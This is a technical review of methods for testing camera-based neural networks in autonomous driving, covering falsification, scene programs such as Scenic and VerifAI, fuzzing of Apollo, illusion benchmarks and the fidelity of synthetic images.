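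This argument assumes that no real network does worse than one that is always wrong. In some braking systems, a network that detects an obstacle in one frame and misses it in the next could make the brake engage and release repeatedly, causing a crash that would not happen with a network that was always right or always wrong. The borders of the region are also approximate, because Breach tests only a sample of starting conditions.

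### Finding the pictures in which the network misses the car

The next step is to sample pictures. Independent random points tend to form clusters and leave gaps, so Dreossi and colleagues used low-discrepancy sequences, which fill the cube more evenly. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the cube, between the share of the points that fall in a box and the share of the cube's volume that the box takes up.

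In a Halton sequence, each coordinate uses its own prime number as a base. To find the sixth point, write 6 in each base, reverse the digits and put them after the point:

- In base 2, 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8.
- In base 3, 6 is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9.
- In base 5, 6 is 11, which becomes 0.11, or 6/25.

The point (3/8, 2/9, 6/25) describes a fairly dark picture of a car about 44 metres away and slightly left of centre. In a lattice sequence, one coordinate is evenly spaced and the others come from multiples of irrational numbers. The i-th of m points is (i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂}), where α₁ and α₂ are irrational and the braces keep only the part after the decimal point.

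The researchers sampled 1,000 lattice points and gave the corresponding pictures to two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. For each network, they fitted a surrogate, a simpler function that predicts from the three coordinates whether the network will report a car. The surrogate interpolates linearly between the sampled points. The algorithm then tests it on new points and, if it is wrong too often, adds more samples and refits it. The loop is not guaranteed to end, but in the group's experience it always did.

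On 300 randomly chosen pictures, the surrogate disagreed with AlexNet in 8.7% of cases and with Inception-v3 in 17.3%. These figures measure the surrogate's errors, not the networks', and Inception-v3 detected the car in more pictures than AlexNet did. AlexNet tended to detect cars in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggested that it might have been trained on too few pictures of cars in that position.

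Other networks do badly on different scenes. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues used a Halton sequence to generate 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet, a detector for self-driving cars, did badly on cars partway along the right side of the road. Yolo, a general-purpose detector, did badly on cars at the far left of the road, and its accuracy also fell as the car's distance grew. The group also proposed a sampling method that uses earlier results to predict the network's score on pictures not yet generated. It then picks the next picture where the predicted score is low or very uncertain.

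A sample of 1,000 points is quite sparse, even in three dimensions. A box that covers a tenth of each coordinate contains only one point on average, and since distance = 200·a₂, the box is 20 metres deep. A smaller blind spot can easily fall between the samples. The brake uses the camera only beyond 30 metres and the drives started within 60, so the relevant pictures have a₂ between 0.15 and 0.30, a range that contains about 150 of the 1,000 points. The surrogate's 8.7% error is an average over the whole cube, so the error for the relevant pictures could be higher or lower. Sampling only the region of uncertainty, as the algorithm prescribes, would have covered it much better.

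### Running the whole system on the suspect cases

AlexNet's surrogate predicted misses in dark pictures, with a₃ = 0.2, in which the car was near the middle of the road, with a₁ between 0.4 and 0.5. Dreossi and colleagues combined such pictures with starts from the region of uncertainty and ran the complete model with the real AlexNet. They reported these results:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Network's answer | Robustness | Outcome |
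|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | missed the car | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | missed the car | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | missed the car | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | missed the car | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 | 45 | missed the car | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 | 50 | missed the car | 9.93 | no collision |
| 27 | 45 | detected the car | 9.09 | no collision |
| 31 | 56 | detected the car | 12.41 | no collision |

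A robustness of −24.60 means that the simulated car ended up 24.6 metres past the obstacle. The model can produce this value because it keeps calculating the car's movement after contact. The value therefore shows that there was a collision, but it is a poor measure of severity, which depends on the speed at impact.

The two drives that started at 27 mph and 45 metres show that the missed detection caused the crash. The researchers moved the car in the picture from the middle of the road to the right edge without changing the speed, distance or brightness. AlexNet then detected it, and the robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09. Moving the car to the left edge also prevented the crash at 31 mph.

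A high robustness value offers some protection against errors in the vehicle model. Donzé and colleagues proved that if a drive scores 9.09, any drive whose distances always differ from its own by less than 9.09 metres also avoids a collision. A somewhat inaccurate brake model would therefore not change the verdict. But moving the car across the road changed the score by 33 metres, so this margin is far too small to allow for a picture in which the network unexpectedly misses the car.

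A small difference in starting distance can also determine whether a miss causes a crash. At 25 mph, the car crashed when it started 40 metres from the obstacle but stopped 7.67 metres short when it started 45 metres away. A threshold in the braking logic may explain this, because the crash was physically avoidable. If the car is still travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, when the radar picks up the obstacle at 30 metres, it needs a deceleration of only 11.2² / (2·30), or about 2.1 m/s², to stop in time. That is roughly a quarter of full braking in the benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues used. If the simulated brakes are similarly strong, an engineer could prevent this collision by changing how the system responds to the radar, without retraining the network.

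### A missed car that makes no difference

The sampling also found a picture in which Inception-v3 missed the car, although it detected the car in all the neighbouring pictures. The picture's coordinates were (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), which put the car 4.88 metres away. This error does not affect braking, because the brake uses radar within 30 metres. When Dreossi and colleagues ran the whole system, it crashed from exactly the same starting speeds as with perfect perception. A developer who tested only the network would probably try to fix this error first, because missing a car at that distance looks like the most dangerous error of all.

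Those speeds ranged from 4 to 40 mph. Stopping from 4 mph within 4.88 metres takes a deceleration of about 0.33 m/s², which any working car can manage. The simulated system failed to stop in that distance even with perfect information, so its braking was much worse than a real car's. This is another reason to treat the collisions as a demonstration of the method rather than an estimate of when real cars would crash.

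The distinction between harmful and harmless errors also matters after deployment. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors that watch a perception network while the car drives. A useful monitor prevents harmful errors and ignores harmless ones, because too many alarms force the driver to take over frequently. Two common classifiers, naive Bayes and decision trees, improved safety no more than random alarms did.

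### The cow detector

For the second case study, Dreossi and colleagues modified a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The simulator runs on the Unity game engine. In the closed-loop test, the car follows a set route while an eight-layer network checks the road for cows. If the network's output is positive, the car brakes to a stop. The researchers trained the network on 800 images and validated it on 200 others. It classified 95% of the validation images correctly.

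They varied three features: the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres either way, its rotation, and the strength of red in the image. They skipped the analysis with perfect and always-wrong perception and searched directly for the network's errors, using a Halton sequence and a regular grid. Both searches found a cluster of errors in one corner of the cube of feature values, and one also found an isolated error elsewhere. They then simulated drives with the misclassified images, and in most of them the car hit the cow.

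These collisions can happen despite an accuracy of 95% because the network's errors on successive images are not independent. While the car approaches, the cow stays in the same place on the road, faces the same way and has the same colour. If the network fails on one combination of these features, it can fail in image after image, which can't be seen from accuracy measured on a set of separate images. The car needs only one correct detection in time to start braking. If the network missed the cow in 5% of images independently, it would miss it five times in a row only once in about 3 million attempts.

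The specification for this test was G(‖s_car − s_cow‖ > 0), which requires the distance between the positions of the car and the cow to stay above zero. If each position is a single point, such as the centre of the body, the car hits the cow while this distance is still well above zero, and the drive counts as safe. The robustness value also cannot become negative, because a distance is never negative. A rule with a minimum distance Δ, like the one Seshia later wrote for an emergency brake, solves both problems.

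### How far the results reach

The braking study covered one car, one background and three features that the researchers chose by hand. AlexNet's trouble with cars in the middle of the road may partly reflect how the car stood out against the desert. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that a full comparison of networks would need other cars and backgrounds. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the appearance of the car, the weather and other objects on the road among the factors that affect an image. Each added feature multiplies the number of possible pictures, which is one reason later tools use special languages to describe scenes and automated methods to search them.

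In the Simulink study, Dreossi and colleagues also named only one picture for each drive, the one for the starting distance. A real camera delivers new images as the car moves forward, and a network that misses another car at 40 metres may detect it at 37. The table therefore does not show how long a miss has to last before it causes a crash. The researchers pointed out that production vehicles combine several kinds of sensor and process video streams, and that the method would need substantial scaling up to handle them.

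AlexNet dates from 2012, and much more capable networks have long since replaced both it and Inception-v3. Their particular blind spots are therefore not evidence about perception in current vehicles, but the method does not depend on the type of network. It only requires running the network on chosen pictures, so a developer can apply it to a modern detector without knowing its inner workings. The counterexamples come from the complete model with the real network in it. The imaginary networks only determine where to look, so an error in the region of uncertainty can make the search miss a failure but cannot create a false one within the simulation.

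The two case studies also show that a developer cannot judge the vehicle's safety from the network's accuracy alone. Neither study measured how often collisions would occur, because the researchers did not sample scenes by their frequency on real roads.

Dreossi and colleagues hoped to turn the search into a proof. A verifier would have to prove the vehicle safe under the simplified assumptions about the network, and then cover the whole region of uncertainty instead of sampling it. Akinwande and colleagues, who cite the study as an earlier combination of falsification with other kinds of analysis, took a related approach in 2026. They started with falsification because it needed the least computation. For each cell of their braking benchmark, they simulated a dense sample of starting states and image conditions and recalculated every apparent crash with higher numerical precision. They marked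 the whole cell as unsafe if they confirmed even one crash. With greyscale images, this removed about a third of the cells before they ran the proof methods, which needed much more computation.

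## Simulator experiments on larger scene spaces: scene programs and automated search

The emergency-braking study described each picture with three numbers, which is enough for one car on one road. With several cars, choosing these numbers at random mostly produces nonsensical scenes, in which cars face sideways or overlap. To address this, *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced a programming language of the same name for describing scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Because this fixes which scenes can occur and how often, the program is a partial environment model.

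### A short scene program

For the car that has stopped in its lane at dusk, a tester could write the following program for the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
param time = Range(1140, 1230)
param weather = Uniform('CLEAR', 'RAIN')
ego = Car
stopped = Car offset by (Range(-1, 1), Range(20, 50)),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
other = Car visible, with viewAngle 30 deg
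require (distance from stopped to other) > 8
require[0.7] other can see ego
```

The first line loads the game's roads and car models. The next two set a random time between 7 pm and 8.30 pm, written as minutes after midnight, and choose clear weather or rain with equal probability. The program gives no position for the ego car, which carries the camera, so Scenic puts it at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The stopped car is 20 to 50 metres ahead, up to a metre to either side, and within 5 degrees of the road's direction. A third car can be anywhere in view.

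The last two lines are constraints. The first is hard, so every scene must have more than 8 metres between the stopped car and the third car. The second is soft, which means Scenic enforces it with a set probability, here 0.7. It requires the ego car to lie within the third car's 30-degree field of view, so that the third car roughly faces the camera. If a fifth of the scenes would satisfy this constraint without enforcement, 76% of the finished scenes satisfy it (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2).

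To produce a scene, Scenic draws all the random values, checks the constraints and starts again if any fails. It also rejects scenes in which objects overlap, leave the road or are out of the camera's view. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. They developed ways to rule out impossible positions in advance, which could cut the number of attempts to a third or less.

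Rejection makes the frequencies in the finished scenes differ from those the tester specified. On a bend, a point 50 metres straight ahead may be off the road, so the scene is rejected. The finished scenes therefore contain a larger share of straight roads than the map does, and the stopped cars on bends are closer. A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate has to compare real traffic with the finished scenes, not with the ranges in the program.

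Scenic can also describe events over time, such as a car that follows its lane and brakes when anything comes within 5 metres. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses such programs to cover many variants of a situation with a few lines of code.

### Testing and retraining a car detector

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to test the SqueezeDet network on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V, with 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather. They trained the network on 4,000 images of one to four cars, then restricted the Scenic program to sunny noons for one test set and to rainy midnights for another. They measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a car in the scene, and recall, the share of the cars that the network finds.

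Precision was 85.7% at noon and 72.8% at midnight, while recall was 94.3% and 92.8%. For every 100 correct boxes, the network drew about 17 false ones at noon and 37 at midnight, but it missed few additional cars at midnight. A vehicle using this network would mainly have more trouble with phantom obstacles at midnight than at noon. Since the time and the weather changed together, the test cannot separate the effect of darkness from that of rain.

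The next experiment used an existing dataset, Driving in the Matrix, which consists of screenshots taken while the game's own software drove. A network trained on 5,000 of these images had a precision of only 62.8% on scenes in which one car partly hides another. Fremont and colleagues wrote a short program for such scenes and replaced 250 of the training images with images generated from it.

They also used Scenic to investigate one case in which the network trained on the 4,000 images reported one car as three. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, with 150 images for each variant. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background left it at 50.5%, so the background mattered least. Other variants showed that the car's angle and closeness to the camera also contributed. They then replaced 400 of the training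 images with scenes of close cars, and compared this with the usual method of cropping, flipping and blurring the failed image.

| Training images | Test images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 screenshots | screenshots | 72.9 | 37.1 |
| 5% replaced with overlapping cars | screenshots | 73.1 | 37.0 |
| 5,000 screenshots | overlapping cars | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| 5% replaced with overlapping cars | overlapping cars | 68.9 | 67.3 |
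| 4,000 general scenes | general scenes | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| 10% replaced with edits of the failed image | general scenes | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| 10% replaced with close cars | general scenes | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| 10% replaced with close cars at a shallow angle | general scenes | 84.0 | 92.1 |

The first four rows are averages over eight training runs. Judging by the spread between runs, the gain of 6.1 points in precision on overlapping cars is probably real, but the gain of 1.6 points in recall could be chance. In the last four rows, training on the close cars improved precision, but the share of cars the network missed rose slightly, from 7.3% to 8.4%. Retraining reduced false boxes, the error the researchers had set out to fix, but did little or nothing to reduce missed cars, which are usually more dangerous. The images of overlapping cars used for training and testing came from the same program,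 so the result does not show that the network would do better on photographs of real overlapping cars.

### Letting a search choose the scenes

If failures are rare, most simulations of randomly sampled scenes find none. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit that connects a description of the scenes to a search for failures. A sampler picks a scene, the simulator runs it, and a monitor calculates a robustness value, which is negative when the system violates its specification. Cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimization use this value to guide the choice of later scenes towards failures, while random and Halton sampling don't use it.

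Cross-entropy sampling updates the distribution it draws from after each round. Suppose it divides the stopped car's possible distances, 20 to 50 metres, into six equal ranges and gives each a probability of 1/6. It runs 100 drives and keeps the ten with the lowest robustness. If six of those ten have the car at 35 to 40 metres, and the sampler moves halfway towards the frequencies among the ten, the probability of that range becomes (1/6 + 6/10) / 2, or about 38%. About 38 of the next 100 drives then have the car in that range, up from about 17 in the first 100. After several rounds, most drives resemble known failures, and the search may miss a different failure at 22 metres.

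Bayesian optimization, like the predictive sampler in the Berkeley group's earlier detector tests, picks scenes whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. This is useful when each simulation is slow, but the predictions become less reliable as the number of features grows. With either method, the share of simulations that fail depends on the search, so it can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail on the road.

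Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test a driving agent in CARLA that received the true positions of other vehicles instead of using a perception network. The agent turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The tests varied that car's speed, when the light changed and the junction. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the agent violated its specification about 21% of the time on one map and 17% on the other. Most failures depended on when the light changed. The agent did worst at junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars often merged into the same lane.

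Better perception would not have prevented these failures. Some of them may not have been crashes, because the specification required the cars to stay more than 5 metres apart at all times. If the monitor measured the distance between the cars' centres, two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes would violate the specification without touching.

### Error tables and training on failures

VerifAI records each failure in an error table, along with the scene's feature values. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) describes how to use such a table for training. A program generates labelled images, keeps those that the network gets wrong and adds them to the training set. After retraining, it repeats the process with the new network. Conventional augmentation modifies the existing training images, whether or not the network already gets them right.

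The table also helps engineers find patterns. If 30 of 50 failures involve a dark car beyond 35 metres, the program can generate more such scenes without waiting for the search to find them. But engineers also need to know how many dark, distant cars the network detected. A sampler that concentrated on such scenes would fill the table with them even if the network failed on them no more often than on others.

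*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft on the ground from camera images. The study ran the whole system in the X-Plane flight simulator, analysed the failures and used them to improve the design. A network repaired this way may learn the quirks of the renderer, so engineers need fresh scenes to test the retrained network and real images to check that the improvement carries over.

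### Searching by gradient

The samplers in VerifAI treat the renderer and the network as closed boxes. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) instead uses a renderer that can calculate how each pixel changes when a scene feature changes. Let s be the list of features, g the renderer, f the network, y the correct answer and L a measure of the network's error. The search computes the gradient of L(f(g(s)), y) with respect to s and takes a small step in the direction that increases the error:

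s ← s + η · ∂L/∂s

where η is the size of the step. The gradient might show, for example, that turning the car clockwise and making it darker both increase the error. With six features, a search without gradients needs seven renderings to measure these effects separately, while a differentiable renderer provides them all in one backward calculation.

The result is a scene with new feature values, not an image with altered pixels. The study used Redner, a differentiable ray tracer, for image classifiers and a different renderer for object detectors. The approach works for any feature that the renderer can differentiate, but it cannot move gradually from one car model to another, and it may stop at a weak local failure. It also needs access to the network's internal calculations and a differentiable renderer, so it cannot use an ordinary game engine.

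When the search rotates or moves the car, a classifier's label stays the same, but a detector's label includes the box around the car, which the program has to recalculate.

### Editing photographs without a scene model

A tester can edit recorded images instead of building scenes. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. It altered images, for example by adding simulated weather, and chose alterations that activated as many of the network's neurons as possible. The aim was to exercise different parts of the network's logic.

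No scene description supplies the correct steering angle, so tools of this kind use metamorphic testing, which compares two outputs of the same system. If T adds rain to a photograph x, the steering angle θ should stay nearly the same:

|θ(x) − θ(T(x))| ≤ ε

A network fails the test if it steers 2 degrees left in the original and 12 degrees left in the rainy version, but it passes if it steers 12 degrees left in both, even when the road is straight. The rule also works only for edits that don't change the correct action. Rain does not change the direction of the road, but it should change a car's speed, and rotating the whole image may require a different steering angle.

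*DeepRoad* (2018) replaced hand-written edits with a generative adversarial network that added one of two kinds of weather. It found thousands of inconsistent outputs from three Udacity steering models. A single weakness can account for many of these, since neighbouring frames of a drive look alike. According to *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a review of simulation methods, *DeepRoad* questioned whether the failures found by earlier tools came from the driving system or from unrealistic edits. The same doubt applies to generated weather, because the network that adds snow may also erase a lane line.

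### Looking for obstacles that Apollo misses

Editing becomes much harder when a vehicle has several sensors, because snow in the camera image has to match the snow in the lidar data. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by changing the scene in a simulator. Their program, SimsV, tested version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, with a lidar and cameras simulated by LGSVL. It started with ten scenes of one obstacle each. In each round, it added, removed, moved, swapped or turned an obstacle, or changed an obstacle's speed. If the new scene scored better than the old one, SimsV kept it for further changes.

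The researchers tried two scores for guiding the search: the number of newly activated neurons, as in DeepTest, and the number of obstacles that Apollo failed to detect. With the first score, most obstacles ended up on the left of the car, while with the second they were spread around it. Activating more neurons did not increase the number of missed obstacles, which is evidence against using neuron activation to find perception failures.

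SimsV checked Apollo's detections against the obstacles in the simulator. Using lidar and cameras together, Apollo had a median recall of 0.6 over 300 five-second rounds. By Pham and colleagues' definition of recall, this means Apollo detected six in ten obstacles, although they described it as six in ten going undetected. The median car appeared in 80% of the frames and the median pedestrian in only 30%.

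They then extended selected rounds to 45 seconds. Of 1,200 rounds, 11 had serious consequences, including eight collisions and one stop for an obstacle that did not exist. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. In another, it detected a pedestrian in about 45% of frames during the four seconds before the crash, and detected them reliably only in the last half second. The system in the previous study would brake after a single detection of a cow, but Apollo's planner evidently needed more than occasional detections.

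The search favoured difficult scenes and the researchers chose which ones to continue, so eight in 1,200 is not a collision rate. Part of the poor recall may come from the simulator. Apollo runs robotaxis in Chinese cities, and its developers presumably trained its networks on real people, who look different from LGSVL's 11 pedestrian models. The setup also left out radar, which Apollo normally uses. The collisions show how perception errors can spread through Apollo's planning software, but not whether its networks would make the same errors on a real street.

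### Shadows that look like lane lines

A search cannot find problems caused by features that the scenes lack. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added 14 features that most tests leave out, including tyre marks, repaired cracks, the shadows of railings and reflections on wet roads. They consulted American and British crash databases, which list shadows, glare and blocked views as contributing causes. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, has 94 CARLA scenes and 50,292 test images, with five levels of severity for each illusion.

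Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images from the simulator. On average, the illusions reduced the share of lane points located correctly by 5.3 percentage points and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for whole lanes, by 10.5 points. The F1 score fell by 6.9 points at the mildest level and 33.9 at the most severe. They called shadows the most disruptive illusion, which is true for lane points, but reflections reduced the F1 score slightly more, by an average of 13.4 points compared with 12.8 for shadows.

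In closed-loop tests, LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model, failed at a rate of 77.5% with illusions and 11.25% without them. A failure meant drifting sideways by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds, whether or not the car crashed. The rates cannot be simple fractions of drives, because eight scenes with five runs each make 40 drives, and 11.25% of 40 is 4.5. Some runs ended in crashes. Light and shadow cast through a railing, which can look like lane lines, caused LMDrive to collide at the side of the road, and tyre marks caused openpilot, a driver-assistance system used in real cars, to hit a wall.

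The researchers also rebuilt four routes on a tabletop course for two small robots. One robot completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them, and the other's completed runs fell from 23 to 4. This confirms that real shadows and patches can mislead such systems, at least on a model road at very low speed.

For realism, 100 people rated 150 simulated and 150 real images on a five-point scale, with three seconds per image. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98. Three lane detectors trained on real photographs had F1 scores of 77 to 97 on real test images, but only 48 to 58 on LanEvil++. Much of this drop reflects harder scenes, since a similar detector trained on the simulator's own images also scored poorly. But additional training on clean simulated images raised the three scores by 9 to 15 points, so the detectors were sensitive to differences between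 simulated and real images that people barely noticed.

### Scene programs written by language models

Writing a program for every situation takes skill and time, so researchers have begun to use language models to write them. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well models of different sizes write Scenic code for CARLA. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) describes a system that looks up relevant material while it writes and revises the scenario in several rounds.

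A generated program can run without errors and still describe the wrong scene. In the dusk program, the line "other can see ego" favours oncoming cars. If a language model wrote "ego can see other" instead, the program would still be valid, but the constraint would have no effect because the third car is always in view of the ego car. Few images would then contain an oncoming car, and a report of passed tests would not reveal the mistake.

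One remedy is to check each finished scenario against a separate specification. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, did this for scenarios in OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language in which the tester states what should happen but not how. For an overtaking manoeuvre, the tester might specify that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. A solver finds a sequence of lanes and positions that satisfies these conditions, a motion planner turns it into realistic driving, and a monitor discards any simulation that departs from the specification. The process takes minutes and guarantees that the scenario matches the formal description, though a description written by a language model could still misstate the request.

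*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) combines the two ideas by having a language model translate an ordinary sentence into constraints and a solver find values that satisfy them. A solver can handle constraints so narrow that Scenic would have to discard a very large number of random scenes to meet them. But the solver's scenes are not a random sample from a stated distribution, so a developer cannot use their pass rate to estimate how often the system fails.

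### What coverage measures leave out

When a search finds no more failures, the developer needs to know whether the tests were varied enough. *WM-Cov* (2026) gives a typical measure. It divides each feature d into bins, such as no, light and heavy rain, and calculates

coverage of d = bins that the tests have filled / bins that exist

It does the same for pairs of features and takes a weighted average. The pairs matter because single features are easy to cover. In the NIST stop-sign grid, which had five features with three levels and one with four, four scenes can fill every single-feature bin, but they cover at most 60 of the 150 pairs of levels and only 4 of the 972 full combinations.

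The denominator contains only bins that somebody defined. If lens dirt is not a listed feature, the score can be 100% even when every test has a clean lens. Adding the lens as a seventh feature with two bins, clean and dirty, lowers the average over single features to about 93%, although the tests have not changed. A high score may mean thorough testing or a short list of features.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores scenario generators on six aspects, including road types, interactions between road users and regional traffic rules. It omits light, weather and sensor condition, so the score is a poor guide to whether a generator can test a camera at dusk. Counting activated neurons does not require a list of scene features, but the inputs still come from the same renderer or edits, and in the Apollo study the count did not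 correlate with missed obstacles.

Developers can use recorded drives to partly check whether the list is complete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues introduced. One estimates how much of the operational design domain a set of recorded scenarios covers. The other estimates how much of the driving data fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios. If 3% of recorded events match no category, the catalogue is incomplete, and the developer can look at those events to find out what is missing. This gives some evidence about u, the share of real scenes that the environment model cannot express. It works only if the recordings are described in enough detail to show what the catalogue lacks; a list of vehicle positions, for example, would not show whether the lens was dirty.

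Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, consider such lists complete only in theory. They replaced the catalogue of obstacles with cubes of different sizes and recorded whether the vehicle crashed or stopped safely. A cube can stand for a box, a fallen tyre or an animal, so testers don't have to list every obstacle. The method suits a sensor that responds mainly to shape, but a camera network that detects a cube may still miss a deer of the same size. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, and instead requires tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Full coverage then depends on which scenarios the designers considered essential.

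## Paired real and synthetic images: how faithful a rendering must be

People rated the LanEvil++ images almost as realistic as photographs, yet lane detectors reacted to differences between the two. A more direct way to judge a renderer is to give a network a photograph and a rendering of the same scene from the same viewpoint, and compare its responses. The tester keeps the network frozen, so any difference in its responses comes from the images.

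Many such pairs come from KITTI, a set of camera and lidar recordings of real drives, and Virtual KITTI, a copy of some of those drives in the Unity game engine. In Virtual KITTI, the vehicles' positions were calculated from the recordings, but trees, buildings and side roads were placed by hand. The pairs therefore match better on the road than beside it, and a network may react differently to the two images because a tree is in the wrong place.

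If the specification gives each image a pass or a fail, testers can use paired images to estimate r, the chance that the system fails on the real image of a scene but passes on its rendering. The estimate is the fraction of pairs in which this happens. But even if it happens in none of 96 independent pairs, r could be as high as 3.1% at 95% confidence, and neighbouring frames of one drive are not independent. Researchers therefore usually compare quantities that vary continuously, which can reveal differences too small to change the pass or fail result.

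### From pixels to evidence

Let x_r be the photograph, x_s the synthetic image and F the frozen network. The simplest comparison is between pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean absolute error and the peak signal-to-noise ratio are

MAE = mean of |x_r − x_s|

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference. A third measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. All three treat the image as a whole. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 80 metres away covers about 420 of the 469,000 pixels in an image of 1,248 by 376. A renderer that left the car out would raise the MAE by at most 0.0009, much less than a slightly different sky would.

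Output agreement compares F(x_r) with F(x_s), and its formula depends on the task. For a network that predicts a steering value θ, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* uses

agreement = exp(−|θ_r − θ_s| / 0.2)

which is 1 for identical predictions and 0.37 when they differ by 0.2. For a network that marks the drivable road, it divides the area marked in both images by the area marked in at least one.

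A tester can also compare the network's internal calculations. If φ(x) is the list of activations in one layer, the cosine distance between the two images is

1 − φ(x_r)·φ(x_s) / (‖φ(x_r)‖ ‖φ(x_s)‖)

A large distance may be harmless, since later layers can ignore much of what an earlier layer calculates.

Differences in the output also vary in importance, since a pedestrian missed in the rendering matters more than a bounding box drawn 10 centimetres too wide. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, proposed four kinds of fidelity that go beyond appearance. They wanted tests on synthetic data to reveal real safety problems, and the absence of problems in those tests to be strong evidence about real behaviour. The simplest version of this idea needs only a function v(x) that is 1 if the network makes a dangerous error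 on x and 0 otherwise. A real image x_r and its synthetic counterpart x_s are then a faithful pair if v(x_r) = v(x_s), however different they look.

A network that gives the same output for a photograph and its rendering may still behave differently in the simulator once the scene changes. Suppose a steering network relies on the lane markings in the photograph but on the edge of the sky in the rendering, and gets the right angle both times. If the tester then bends the lane in the simulator and leaves the sky alone, the network may steer straight on, although it would have followed the bend on a real road. This matters because developers use renderers mainly for scenes that nobody has photographed.

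### Measuring which parts of the image decide the output

Decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) compares the parts of the two images that determine the network's output. A program starts from an image x and searches for a slightly altered image x* that shifts the output by a set amount, 0.1 in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. It does this by minimizing

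(s(x*) − s_target)² + w · mean|x* − x| + λ · TV(x*)

where s is the steering value or, for a network that marks areas, the average probability it assigns to the pixels. The second term keeps the change small, and the third, total variation, discourages speckle. From the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, the program picks the one closest to the original. The evidence map M(x) is the size of the change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels. Large values mark places where a change moves the output.

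The program averages each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculates

DFF = (1/256) · Σ (M_r − M_s)²

where the sum covers all cells. Despite the name, a lower value means higher fidelity. A second version, C-DFF, uses a separate network to label the cells as road, sky, pole and so on, averages the evidence within each class, and compares those averages. This shows an engineer which kinds of object gained or lost influence.

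A measure like this could respond to any difference between two images, so the researchers tested it on a case where they knew the answer. They fine-tuned two copies of a steering network on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch gave the correct steering value and the road gave no information. For the other, the patch was meaningless, so it had to keep using the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch to match the original network's prediction. Both copies agreed with the original equally well (a score of 0.66), but the DFF between the original and the copy that used the patch was 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the copy that used the road. The evidence map of the copy that used the patch was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance.

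### Ten image generators and 96 pairs

The main experiment compared 96 KITTI photographs with synthetic counterparts from ten diffusion models. Each model turned a map of the objects in a Virtual KITTI frame into an image in Virtual KITTI's style. The researchers ran three frozen systems on every pair: a steering network and the drivable-road and lane-line parts of YOLOP, a network for several driving tasks. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases.

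They ranked the cases by apparent fidelity, which combined SSIM with output agreement, and by how far the evidence shifted, taking the worse of the DFF and C-DFF ranks. In 426 cases (14.8%), the synthetic image appeared faithful although the evidence had shifted considerably. Of these, 163 were for steering, 116 for drivable road and 147 for lane lines.

The ranking method alone would produce most of that share. If apparent fidelity and evidence were unrelated, 13.5% of cases, or about 389, would still fall into this group. The actual count is about 37 higher, which is a small excess but more than chance explains. Good scores for appearance and output therefore did not make a hidden shift less likely, though the count does not show that such shifts are unusually common.

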